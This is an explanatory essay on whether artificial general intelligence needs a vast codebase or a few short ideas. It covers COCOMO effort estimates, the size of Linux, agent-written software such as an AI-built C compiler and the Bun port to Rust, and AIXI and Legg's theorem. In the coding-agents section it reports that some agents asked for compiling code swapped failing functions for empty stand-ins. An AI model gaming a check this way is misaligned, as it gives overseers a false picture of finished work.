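# Whether Artificial General Intelligence Needs a Very Large Codebase or a Few Clever Algorithms

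## The argument and its steps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people can, though definitions vary. People have long disagreed about how much software someone would have to write to build one. Some compare the job to writing an operating system, which takes thousands of programmers to build and maintain. Others expect a short program, based on a few good ideas, that a handful of people or even one person could write. The dispute matters for policy because people who control funding can slow a project with a large payroll, but they have much less power over someone with a clever idea and a cheap computer.

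A short version of the argument appeared in June 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning and its errors, in the comments under rwallace's *Why safety is not safe* (2009). The post argued that stalled technology threatens civilisation more than dangerous technology does. One commenter, asciilifeform, agreed and added that research on making AGI safe before anyone had built one was a waste, because "the bored teenager who finally puts together an AGI in his parents' basement" would not have read it. An opponent replied that this scenario made no sense, and that if anyone ever built AGI, it would be a team of geniuses after years of work.

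Asciilifeform asked why AGI should be beyond a single intelligent person with a modern computer and a sufficiently unorthodox idea. The opponent admitted to knowing little about how breakthroughs happen, but said that sometimes a few core insights are enough, as with Einstein in the patent office, and sometimes it takes a big collective effort, as with the Human Genome Project. To the opponent, AGI looked more like the genome project. Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), wrote only about two percent of it, and the opponent argued that a mind ought to be harder to build than an operating system.

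A third commenter objected to the "ought", arguing that no law of nature makes causes as large as their effects, so the vast consequences of AGI don't show how much work it takes to build. Only a "more mechanistic route", an account of how such a system would work, could settle that. The opponent withdrew the phrase but kept the example as an inductive argument that AGI will probably take more than one person because other software projects do. Even if an AI did much of the later work by improving itself, people would first have to get it to the point where it could do so.

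According to asciilifeform, the first artificial mind would come from something like a mathematician's "aha!" moment, and the missing key "could ultimately fit on a t-shirt". This was an argument against Douglas Lenat, who said that intelligence is ten million rules and whose Cyc project set out to write down common sense by hand. The only justification offered, asciilifeform granted, was that several AGI projects on the scale of pyramid-building had failed. Someone pointed out that they would also have failed if AGI takes both a deep insight and a project of that size, and the reply was that it may well take both. That seems right, because the failures are evidence that size is not enough but don't show whether a project could succeed without it.

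The two percent figure is also ambiguous. In a 1996 interview reproduced in Softpanorama's *Portraits of Open Source Pioneers*, Torvalds agreed that he had written very little of the current kernel, measured by lines. But he kept close control of what he called the really basic stuff, such as memory management and the common file-system layer, on which everything else depends. Other people wrote most of the device drivers, which let the kernel work with particular hardware. A small kernel takes much less work, and the programmer who writes as antirez guesses that perhaps one person in a thousand, or in ten thousand, could finish one alone, and points to the many that hobbyists have published. So the analogy depends on whether a first AGI would resemble a first working kernel or one that already runs on nearly every machine in the world.

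John Carmack, who co-founded the games company id Software and was lead programmer of Doom and Quake, estimated in August 2022 that AGI will likely take "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions of lines of code". Speaking in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Carmack* (2022) episode, he allowed that nobody can be certain about any of this. He said one person could conceivably write that much code, unlike a new web browser or operating system. He bet that fewer than six insights were missing, each short enough to fit on the back of an envelope. The estimate was part of his decision to work on AGI rather than cheap nuclear fission, which would have meant politics and "decent sized teams". AGI seemed to him to offer a single person perhaps the highest leverage in history.

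Carmack qualified the number in two ways in the same interview. The insights would have to work together with "GPUs at scale" (GPUs are chips that do many calculations at once) and with data already available to everyone. The code would also first produce something like a toddler with severe learning difficulties, able to learn in a recognisably human way. A lone programmer would be enough only for this first stage. Carmack said one can then "deploy an army of engineers", along with cognitive scientists and education specialists, to develop the system into what he calls a universal remote worker, an AI that does anything a person can do through a computer.

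Carmack's forecast of 55 or 60 percent by about 2030 was likewise for "signs of life", meaning the toddler. Clark (2022), in *The code for AGI will be simple*, a mailing-list thread about the interview, reported it as a 60 percent chance that computers will do everything at least as well as people. In a more useful reply, Telmo Menezes agreed with Carmack "in a sense" but noted that a few lines of modern Python code rely on decades of other people's work. He asked how many lines are in the Linux kernel. Including that older software makes the line count far larger, but it raises the labour estimate less, because somebody starting today does not have to write it again.

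### Code, weights and what "size" can mean

Source code is the instructions that programmers, or now machines, write for a computer. In a conventional program, the code specifies the behaviour. If a tax program has to handle a new deduction, somebody adds lines for it, so the codebase grows with the number of things the program can do.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, and in these the code and the behaviour come apart. The code describes a general calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the weights. The basic unit takes inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function *f*:

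*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

A network consists of many such units in layers, each layer feeding the next. With random weights the output is noise. Training is the procedure that finds better weights. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how wrong the output is (the loss, *L*), works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

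*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the size of the step. Then it moves on to the next example, and for large models this continues over trillions of pieces of text. No programmer chooses the individual weights, and what a trained network has learned about chemistry or French is stored in those weights, not in the source code.

A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If a programmer changes both numbers to 10,000, the layer has a hundred million weights, but the program stays the same length. The larger layer requires more compute, which is the amount of calculation needed to train, test or run the system. For a given kind of network, training compute rises roughly with the number of weights times the amount of data, so a program of a few hundred lines can take months to run on a building full of chips.

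"Size" can therefore mean at least four things: the length of the code, the number of weights, the amount of training data, or the effort of finding the idea. These can vary almost independently, and people in this dispute often switch between them. The Linux comparison is about the length of the code, while the t-shirt is about the length of the key idea, which can be short and still take a very long time to find. When Carmack announced in 2019 that he would work on AGI, in a statement that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, he called it a problem "where the solution really isn't in sight". Three years later he suspected that early versions of all the missing steps were already somewhere in the published literature, which nobody has time to read in full. He also remarked that the big laboratories can reproduce each other's work within a month or two of an announcement. If he is right about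 both, finding the ideas takes much more effort than writing the code.

Neither side in the 2009 exchange said much about compute. The closest remark came from asciilifeform, who would bet on the teenager over a NASA-like bureaucracy, "especially if a computer is all that's required to play", and much depends on whether that condition holds.

### From a large codebase to control of money

The commenters of 2009 were arguing about who would build AGI and whether safety research would reach them. To get from there to a policy of slowing AGI by limiting funds takes four links:

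1. AGI needs a very large codebase.
2. A large codebase needs many people.
3. Many people need much money.
4. Governments, funders or investors can control that money.

If all four steps hold, funding control can slow AGI. Each step is a matter of degree, and doubts about them compound. Someone who gives the first step an 80 percent chance, and each later step an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴).

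If the first link fails and the code is short, a shortage of programmers will not hold AGI back. Money may still matter, because the short program may need compute that only a rich organisation can buy, or years of paid research before anyone finds it. Carmack's own company, Keen Technologies, is a partial example, since it raised $20 million in the month of the interview, according to Thurrott's *John Carmack interview about AGI*. Showing that AGI is a small program therefore defeats this argument for funding control but leaves its conclusion open, because the need for expensive hardware could still support it.

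The second link could fail even if the codebase is enormous, because machines can write code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in March 2026 that he had probably not typed a line of code since December (Fortune, 2026). He was relying on coding agents, AI models that write, run and correct software over many steps. This is one expert's account of his own habits, and it doesn't show how large a system a small group can finish and maintain. A large group may also contribute more than typing. Torvalds, in a remark that Willison filed in 2007, warned programmers against believing that they can design anything better than what comes out of "ruthless massively parallel trial-and-error with a feedback cycle". On that view, many contributors do some of the designing by trying things and finding out what breaks. Agents might take over that work too, which would replace some spending on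 salaries with spending on compute.

The third link fails if people work without pay. Linux, the standard example of a codebase too big for one person, began without a large budget because volunteers wrote much of the early code. A funding cut has little effect on unpaid contributors, though they still need income and computers.

If only the fourth step fails, AGI is expensive but nobody can use the expense to delay it. The money might come from many countries and private investors, so that a project refused in one place could move to another. Or the sum might be too small for any authority to notice. The cost would still determine who can build AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky observes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that AGI researchers who have started companies know very well that they can run out of venture capital. Lack of money can clearly stop one firm, but it doesn't follow that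 anyone can withhold money from all the firms at once.

The main positions differ in what they expect to be scarce:

- For the Linux commenter of 2009 it is labour, because a mind is a large engineering project like other large software.
- For asciilifeform it is one insight, which could come to anybody.
- Carmack expects a few insights and a modest amount of code to be enough, given plenty of chips and data.
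- A contributor to *Advice for AI makers*, a LessWrong thread of 2010, expects talent and time to be the limit: safe AGI would occupy several geniuses for a decade or two, AGI of any kind somewhat less, and this is why amateurs have not already caused a disaster.
- Joshua Fox, writing with Kaj Sotala, in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan* (2013), described the few AGI designs then open to inspection, such as OpenCog, as "big, messy systems" whose parts might combine in ways that nobody had anticipated.
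- The compromise from the 2009 thread is that AGI takes both the insight and the pyramid, in which case a small group could find the idea and still be unable to build the thing.

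## From lines of code to people and money

The 2009 commenter who compared AGI with Linux assumed that a large program needs many people. Software engineers have tried for decades to estimate how many, because a firm bidding for a contract has to name a price before writing the program. They usually guess the finished program's length, then use a formula to convert it into labour.

### Estimating effort from size

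The best-known formula comes from COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which Barry Boehm published in 1981. Boehm directed software research at the aerospace company TRW, and he fitted the model to data from 63 projects, mostly of 2,000 to 100,000 lines. In its simplest version,

*E* = *a* × *K*ᵇ

where *E* is the effort in person-months, *K* is the length of the program in thousands of lines, and *a* and *b* are constants. The constant *a* is the effort for a program of a thousand lines, and the exponent *b* determines how quickly effort grows from there. With *b* = 1, a program twice as long takes twice the work. With *b* = 1.20 it takes 2.3 times the work, and with *b* below 1 a long program costs less per line than a short one.

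Boehm published three pairs of constants for different types of project. *COCOMO* (2016), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, lists them with his descriptions. For "organic" projects, where fairly small teams work in a familiar setting, *a* is 2.4 and *b* is 1.05. For "embedded" projects, where the program must fit tightly coupled hardware and procedures, as in air traffic control, *a* is 3.6 and *b* is 1.20. "Semidetached" projects fall in between, with constants of 3.0 and 1.12.

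A program of 20,000 lines is at the low end of Carmack's "tens of thousands". With the organic constants, the effort is 2.4 × 20¹·⁰⁵, or about 56 person-months, a little under 5 person-years. COCOMO's formula for calendar time, 2.5 × *E*⁰·³⁸ months, gives just under a year, so the average staff is about five people. For 40 million lines, roughly the headline size of the Linux kernel, the effort is 2.4 × 40,000¹·⁰⁵, or about 163,000 person-months. That is 13,600 person-years, or by the calendar formula, about 680 people working for 20 years. With the embedded constants, the same program takes about 100,000 person-years.

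Even the published constants may be wrong. Shape of Code repeated the fit on Boehm's own data and got about the same exponents for embedded projects and slightly lower ones for semidetached projects. For organic projects, though, the exponent was 0.6, or 0.7 after removing outliers, compared with Boehm's 1.05. The post suggests that mistakes in the printed data could explain the gap. The table gives the effort in person-years under each set of constants.

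| Constants | *a* | *b* | 20,000 lines | 40 million lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm, organic | 2.4 | 1.05 | 4.6 | 13,600 |
| Boehm, semidetached | 3.0 | 1.12 | 7.2 | 35,700 |
| Boehm, embedded | 3.6 | 1.20 | 10.9 | 99,900 |
| Shape of Code, organic refit | 8.2 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 390 |
| Shape of Code, organic refit without outliers | 5.5 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 760 |

The five estimates are within a factor of three of each other for the short program, but they differ by a factor of about 250 for the long one, almost entirely because of *b*. Shape of Code gives the standard error of the fitted exponents as 0.1 to 0.2. Adding 0.1 to *b* raises the estimate for 20,000 lines by about a third but nearly triples the estimate for 40 million. Applying the formula to 40 million lines is also a large extrapolation, since that is 400 times the length of the longer programs in Boehm's usual range.

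Other data leave the exponent uncertain. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) gives a fit for 46 products that one organisation wrote in COBOL, a business programming language. Size was measured by the number of entities and transactions a product handled, not by lines of code, and the exponent was 1.049, almost exactly Boehm's figure. But the standard error was 0.125, so two standard errors either side gives a range of 0.80 to 1.30. Because that range includes values below and above 1, the data don't show whether large programs cost more or less per unit of size.

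Shape of Code concludes that nobody should take COCOMO seriously any more. *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (2016) defends it against newer methods and recommends it to anyone who has collected the right data. But it recommends the 2000 version, which uses many facts about a project besides its length, so the two sources disagree less than they seem to. Nobody knows those facts about AGI, so this argument can only use the crude version, which has the least support.

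Boehm's adjustments for staff ability give some idea of how much effort talent could save. In the more detailed version of his 1981 model, the most capable analysts need about half the effort of the least capable, and the same is true of programmers, so the best team needs about a quarter of the effort of the worst. A quarter of 13,600 person-years is still 3,400. The adjustments come from ordinary industrial projects, however, and someone who expects a genius to build AGI will object that those projects didn't include anyone that capable.

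The other input, the length of the program, is also a guess. Shape of Code's *another nail for the coffin of past effort estimation research* (2021) notes that different people write the same small program in widely different numbers of lines. It also compares how many lines developers expected to add or change with how many they actually did, over 2,692 tasks. The best fit was

*actual* = 5.9 × *estimated*⁰·⁷²

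A developer who expected to change 10 lines typically changed about 31, while one who expected to change 1,000 changed about 850. These developers were estimating their own next task in an existing system. Estimates of how much code an AGI would need are presumably much less accurate, because there is no design to start from.

So the formula can't reliably estimate the labour needed for a very large AGI codebase, but it does support a weaker claim. Under any of the constants, a few people could write a 20,000-line program. A 40-million-line program would take thirty people thirteen years even by the lowest estimate in the table, and the published constants put it far beyond the reach of any small group working by hand.

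### What Linux would have cost

*More Than a Gigabuck* (Wheeler, 2001) estimates the cost of developing Red Hat Linux 7.1, a distribution that packages the Linux kernel with the other programs needed for a usable system. Wheeler excluded duplicate files and automatically generated code, counted 30,152,114 lines, and used the organic constants to convert them into 7,956 person-years. He multiplied the average American programmer's salary in 2000, $56,286, by 2.4 to cover offices, equipment and support staff, which gave about $135,000 per person-year. The total was $1.07 billion.

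Wheeler applied the formula to each package separately and added the results, because different groups had written nearly all of the packages independently. If he had treated the 30 million lines as one program, the same constants would have given about 10,100 person-years. Whenever *b* is above 1, the formula gives fewer person-years for a codebase that divides into parts whose authors can work independently. The person-years in a large AGI codebase would therefore depend on how well it divides, as well as on its length.

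At Wheeler's rate, the 20,000-line program costs about $630,000. The 40-million-line program costs $1.8 billion with the organic constants and $13.5 billion with the embedded ones. A wealthy enthusiast could pay for the short program without any funding authority knowing, but a project with a payroll in the billions would be hard to hide. The argument for funding control therefore holds only if the cost of AGI is near the top of this range.

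The kernel alone has since outgrown the whole distribution that Wheeler measured. sk's *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* reports results from four counting tools run on a test version from June 2026. A raw count of all lines in all files gives 43.2 million, and the tools that recognise programming languages best give about 42.6 million. The figure is about 32.4 million without comments and blank lines, which COCOMO excludes. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) reported 40,063,856 lines for a version from early 2025, twice as many as in 2015, but that count must include comments and blank lines.

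One of the tools that sk used also prints a COCOMO estimate for the 2026 kernel of 595 people working for 220 months at a cost of $1.47 billion. That is 10,900 person-years at about $135,000 each. Wheeler's estimate has the same rate, so the tool appears to still use the salary and overhead he took from 2000, and the $1.47 billion would then reflect wages from 2000 rather than 2026.

An earlier update of Wheeler's study by the Linux Foundation, the industry body that supports Linux, put the kernel at $1.4 billion and a whole distribution, Fedora 9, at $10.8 billion. The kernel has at least doubled in size since then, yet its two estimates are nearly equal. Assumptions about wages and constants evidently affect the result as much as the code does. LWN, a Linux news site, reported a talk whose speaker complained that COCOMO routinely produces "enormous numbers" that nobody can support with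 data, and these figures support the complaint.

All of these are estimates of what a conventional company would have had to spend, and nobody actually spent that money. Wheeler recalls that Bill Gates asked in 1976 which hobbyist could put three "man-years" into a program and then give it away, and answers that thousands of developers now do so. Unpaid enthusiasm explains only part of this work, though. The Linux Foundation's *Estimating the Total Cost of a Linux Distribution* counted over 3,200 developers from 200 companies who had worked on the kernel in the two years before its publication. Companies therefore paid for much of the labour on Linux, and no single funder could have stopped the work by withdrawing.

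### Adding people to a project

COCOMO converts size into person-years, but managers can't freely trade people for time. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, stated what is now called Brooks's law in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the system, and only the people already doing the work can teach them. Some tasks also can't be divided. And people whose work overlaps have to coordinate, so if each of *n* people has to keep in touch with all the others, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and the 680 people in the COCOMO estimate make over 230,000.

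This is one reason to expect an exponent above 1 for a tightly connected program. Linux avoids much of the problem because someone writing a driver for a network card rarely needs to talk to someone writing a driver for a camera. Thousands of people can contribute at once because most of them work at the edges of Linux rather than on the core that Torvalds guarded.

If an AGI were a large program of that kind, more funding would speed up its development and cuts would slow it down. If every part of the program affected every other, extra staff would add much less. A funding cut would then do less damage than its size suggests, because a project that loses half of its people also loses about three-quarters of the pairs that have to coordinate. Brooks's law is usually a warning to managers who want to spend more, but it also gives a reason to doubt that forcing them to spend less would cause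 a proportional delay.

### Why operating systems are so long

Most of the kernel has little to do with the basic idea of an operating system. Wheeler measured a version with about 2.4 million lines, of which 57 percent were in the directory for device drivers. Another 18 percent were code for particular types of processor, and about 7 percent were for the many file systems that Linux can read. Everything else, including the parts that allocate memory and processor time, came to less than a fifth.

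Twenty-five years later, sk gives the same explanation for the kernel's size. The driver for AMD's graphics chips alone has about 6.35 million lines, more than twice the length of the 2001 kernel. About a third of one large batch of changes was files that define the chips' registers, and a program had generated most of those files. The kernel grew by about 563,000 lines between versions 7.1 and 7.2, even though developers were deleting support for old hardware, and very little of the growth was in the core.

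Whole distributions are also long because they contain alternatives. Red Hat Linux 7.1 had two major desktop environments, two word processors, two spreadsheets and two web servers. People also expect old files to open and old programs to run, so code for a forgotten format tends to stay until someone decides that nobody needs it. Each of these is useful to somebody, but none of them shows how much code a usable computer needs.

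The Viewpoints Research Institute, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Alan Kay, tried to find that out with a project called STEPS, which ran from about 2007 to 2012. The institute aimed to rebuild personal computing, including the desktop, office programs, web browser, email and the compilers they all need, in about 20,000 lines of code. That would fit in a 400-page book with 50 lines per page. Red Hat Linux 7.1 is 1,500 times as long, although it also does many things that STEPS never attempted, such as supporting a huge range of hardware.

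The researchers saved code by making each mechanism as general as possible. A single graphics system drew everything from letters to windows, so rotating a window and its contents to any angle took two more lines. A series of small languages, each built on the one before, covered everything from machine instructions to JavaScript in under 2,000 lines, and adding another language such as Prolog typically took one or two hundred more. The system ran slowly as a result. The project produced impressive working demonstrations but no finished system that an office could have used instead of Windows.

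STEPS makes it plausible that most of the code in an ordinary system exists for reasons of history, speed and variety. It doesn't prove this, because nobody knows how much its code would have grown before it became a usable product. STEPS also shows a weakness in counting lines, since finding the short version of a program can take more work than writing the long one. COCOMO estimates about 5 person-years for 20,000 lines, but several researchers worked on STEPS for about five years.

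The Linux kernel's size is good evidence about systems in which people write down every special case, but it is hardly evidence at all about a system that learns its special cases. A neural network can learn chemistry from examples without a programmer writing a chemistry driver, while the kernel has no comparable way to learn a graphics chip. The Linux commenter could reply that the world is at least as varied as computer hardware, and that an AGI would have to cope with French, contract law and chemistry. That variety would make the codebase grow like the drivers directory, and probably never stop, only if every subject needed its own hand-written module.

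The comparison does hold for some of the software around a learning system, which has to run on real chips and recover when one fails. It also holds for a product that millions of people rely on, which accumulates special cases as Linux did. But we can't infer from either how much code a first AGI would need.

### What coding agents change

COCOMO and Brooks's law both assume that people write the code. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which AI agents wrote it instead. Carlini had 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the C language from scratch. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. Each agent repeatedly claimed a task by writing a small file, worked on it, merged its changes with everyone else's, and started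 the next task in a fresh session. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile a bootable Linux kernel for three types of processor and pass 99 percent of most compiler test suites.

The organic constants give 100,000 lines about 25 person-years, which would cost $3.4 million at Wheeler's rate. The agents cost less than a hundredth of that, but they did not deliver what a team would have delivered for $3.4 million. Even with all optimisations on, their compiler produced slower code than GCC, the standard free compiler, does with all optimisations off. It needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and it could not compile every project. Its own assembler and linker, which do the last steps of translation, were still buggy. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but mostly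 failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. He judged that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do.

The agents also ran into something like Brooks's law. They don't need months of training as new employees do, but a task that can't be divided holds them up too. As long as there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was one big task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs.

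A larger job followed within months. Jarred Sumner had written the first version of Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript, by himself in a year, in a language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the code had grown to 535,496 lines and had repeated memory errors, many of which the Rust language rules out automatically. Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate all of it into Rust. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product.

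Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how Zig patterns should map onto Rust, then tried the result on three files before going on to all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for mistakes in it, seeing only the changes and not the reasoning behind them. The first full draft didn't compile, and at one point there were about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Sumner watched the process, and when something went wrong he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Eleven days after the start, the new version passed the whole test suite on every platform. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices.

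Sumner thinks this would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year by hand. Rewrites also tend to overrun. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the usual pattern, in which a nine-month estimate turns into two years or more because other people keep adding features to the old version. A translation that takes eleven days has far fewer new features to catch up with.

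The organic constants give about 147 person-years for 535,496 lines, while Sumner estimates that a manual port would take 3. If both figures are even roughly right, most of the saving comes from having a finished program to copy, which a human team would also have had. The agents reduced the three person-years to eleven days of one engineer's attention, about a hundredfold saving in labour. The saving in money was much smaller, because the agents cost $165,000 and three person-years cost about $400,000 at Wheeler's old rate, or more at present salaries. The number of people on a project is now a poor guide to its cost, and even the cost is low enough for a small group to raise.

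Sumner distinguishes merging the new version from releasing it. After the merge, his team went through 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known regressions, things that had worked in the old version but failed in the new one. Some came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, an instruction the program needed was inside a check of a kind that Rust leaves out of the finished product, so the instruction was left out too. In July, Willison found the Rust version in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on millions of machines, but Bun still offered that version only as a preview. The eleven days show how fast agents can write and test code, but making the software dependable took longer.

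Both projects cost about 20 cents a line. At that rate, the 32.4 million lines of the Linux kernel would cost about $6.5 million, compared with the COCOMO tool's estimate of $1.47 billion. This assumes that the exponent for agents is 1. Nobody has measured it, and Carlini's trouble with repairs that broke other things suggests that it may be higher, at least for the model he used. But even if the real cost were ten times as much, organizations smaller than a government or a giant company could pay for a codebase of that length.

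The bigger obstacle is that someone or something has to check whether the code is right. Bun had its old version and a test suite that makes over a million checks, written in a language that didn't depend on whether Bun itself was in Zig or Rust. The compiler project had GCC and tests other people had written over decades. Carlini put most of his effort into tests and feedback, and warns that the check has to be nearly perfect or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Sumner saw this happen when he asked for code that compiled. Some agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which did compile, and he had to change the reviewing agents' instructions to stop it.

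Paul Dix, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks this objection underrates the Bun port. He argues that anyone who can build a verification system and give proper direction can have AI produce highly complex software and refine it until it works. That may well be true, but the labour then goes into the verification system. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, reached a related conclusion after reading the code of Carlini's compiler. According to Willison's (2026) summary of his review, Lattner argues that AI automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

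For AGI there is no earlier version to translate and no suite of tests that only an AGI could pass. An agent can still check parts of the work, such as whether new training code runs faster or whether a changed network makes fewer errors on text it has not seen, and it can try variations all night. It is much harder to check that a system can do nearly all intellectual work, because a system that has learned to pass the available tests may still fail at work for which nobody has written a test. So coding agents make it far cheaper to write a large program once somebody can say what it should do, but they are much less help to a group that doesn't yet know what to build.

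## How short the program could be in principle

We can ask how short an AGI program could be if nothing in it were wasted, since the history of Linux can't settle how much code an AGI needs. Mathematicians have studied this question for programs in general, and the size of the human genome gives a limit for the one kind of general intelligence that already exists.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

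*K*(*x*) = min { |*q*| : *U*(*q*) = *x* }

Here *U* is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, *q* is a program for it, and |*q*| is the length of *q* in bits. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very low complexity, since a one-line program prints them. The first million digits of π also have a very low complexity, although they look random. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

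The length of the shortest program depends on the computer, but only up to a constant, because a program for one computer will run on another with a fixed-length interpreter in front of it. The constant hardly matters for gigabytes of data, but it matters a lot for a program that might fit on a t-shirt, a point Telmo Menezes makes about Python.

The definition also ignores running time, so a ten-line program counts as short even if it would take billions of years to finish. No general method can find the shortest program. If someone builds an AGI in a million lines, we will know that a million lines are enough, but not whether a shorter program would work.

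### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has defined an ideal agent, AIXI, in a single formula. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he calls it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, and the quotation marks are his. In each cycle of interaction with its environment, the agent takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, such as 1 for winning a game of chess.

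The agent doesn't know how its environment works, so the formula includes every program that could be producing what the agent perceives. Each program has a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where *l* is its length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple explanations count for more. Any possible course of events up to the agent's last cycle, *m*, then has the total weight

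*w* = Σ 2⁻ˡ

summed over all programs that would return exactly those observations and rewards in response to those actions. The action in cycle *k* is

*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × *w*

Each Σ sums over everything the environment might return, and each max picks the best action at that point. The two alternate until the end of the agent's life, much as a chess program looks ahead through its own moves and its opponent's. The agent learns because a program drops out of the sum as soon as its output conflicts with what happened.

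Hutter sees no reason why ideally rational behaviour should lack a simple description, since the simple rule *z* → *z*² + *c* generates endlessly detailed fractals. He expects logic and creativity to emerge from AIXI, his formula for such behaviour, though he admits that most such claims still need proof. AIXI is at least a good argument against the view that general intelligence must take a long text to define.

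It doesn't follow that anyone could write a short AGI, because no computer can calculate *w*. Calculating it would require knowing which of infinitely many programs will ever produce the right output, and no procedure can work this out in general. Hutter thought in 2012 that AIXI was limit-computable, meaning that a procedure could keep revising its answer until it settled on the right one, even if nobody could tell when it had. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI is not limit-computable, but found a limit-computable version whose expected reward comes as close to the optimum as one likes.

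If we limit the length and running time of the candidate programs, we get a version called AIXI*tl*, which a computer could run in principle. Its code would be short, but it would take far too long to do anything useful. So if running time didn't matter, we would already have a program short enough to print on the t-shirt. The 2009 commenters needed to know how short a program can be if it also has to run on hardware that somebody can buy, and AIXI doesn't help with that.

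Practical approximations have had modest results. One, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses a data-compression method to predict the environment and samples possible futures instead of examining them all. It learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

AIXI also starts with essentially no knowledge of the world. Hutter says that a robot with an AIXI brain would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar point about self-driving cars. No agent can beat AIXI in one environment without doing worse than AIXI in another, but an agent that starts out knowing a good deal about Earth will do better on Earth, so AIXI would be a poor choice to drive a car. A practical system has to get that knowledge from its code or its data.

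### Legg's theorem

AIXI's definition is short, but no computer can run it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) showed that, in one sense, no computable program is nearly as general and nearly as short. He considered programs that predict the next bit in an endless sequence of zeros and ones. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right. Legg proved that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*.

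The proof is short. Take any predictor *p*, ask it for its first prediction, and write down the opposite bit. Show *p* that bit, ask for the next prediction, write down the opposite again, and carry on forever. The predictor is wrong about every bit of the resulting sequence. But the sequence is easy to describe, because a program for it needs only *p* and a few instructions for running *p* and reversing its answers. If those instructions take *c* bits, the sequence has a complexity of at most *K*(*p*) + *c*. Now suppose that *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It can't learn this one, so this one must have a complexity above *n*:

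*n* < *K*(contrary sequence) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *c*

A predictor of roughly *n* + 2 log₂ *n* bits is long enough. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side and follows one that agrees with the data so far. Nearly all of its length encodes the number of those programs that keep producing output forever. The predictor needs this number to determine when to stop waiting for the others.

A predictor that can learn anything a one-megabyte program might generate has to be about a megabyte long, even with unlimited data and computing time. Legg extends the result to agents that act to earn rewards, since they have to predict which actions will earn them. This seems to support the view that AGI needs a large codebase.

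However, a short predictor can learn many sequences far more complex than itself. Suppose a block of a million random bits repeats forever. The sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, but a tiny program that looks for repetition will learn it by copying the block from the data. A sequence requires a long predictor only if it contains something that can't be learned by observing it.

Legg shows that such sequences also take an enormous number of steps to compute. One short predictor learns every sequence whose first *n* bits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, once *n* is large enough. After seeing *n* bits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, discards those whose output doesn't match the data, and uses the first that remains to predict the next bit. Any sequence it fails to learn must exceed the 2ⁿ limit again and again, and that limit is already above 10³⁰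 steps for the first hundred bits and doubles with each further bit. The processes that produce the weather or tomorrow's newspaper seem unlikely to require that much computation.

But the short predictor is no use in practice either. After a hundred bits, it must run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps for a single prediction. The theorem is harder to dismiss for predictors that are fast enough to use. Reversing each predicted bit takes almost no computation, so a fast predictor fails on a sequence that is nearly as fast to compute. Encryption produces sequences rather like this. A good encryption program is short and fast, and its output looks random to anyone without the key.

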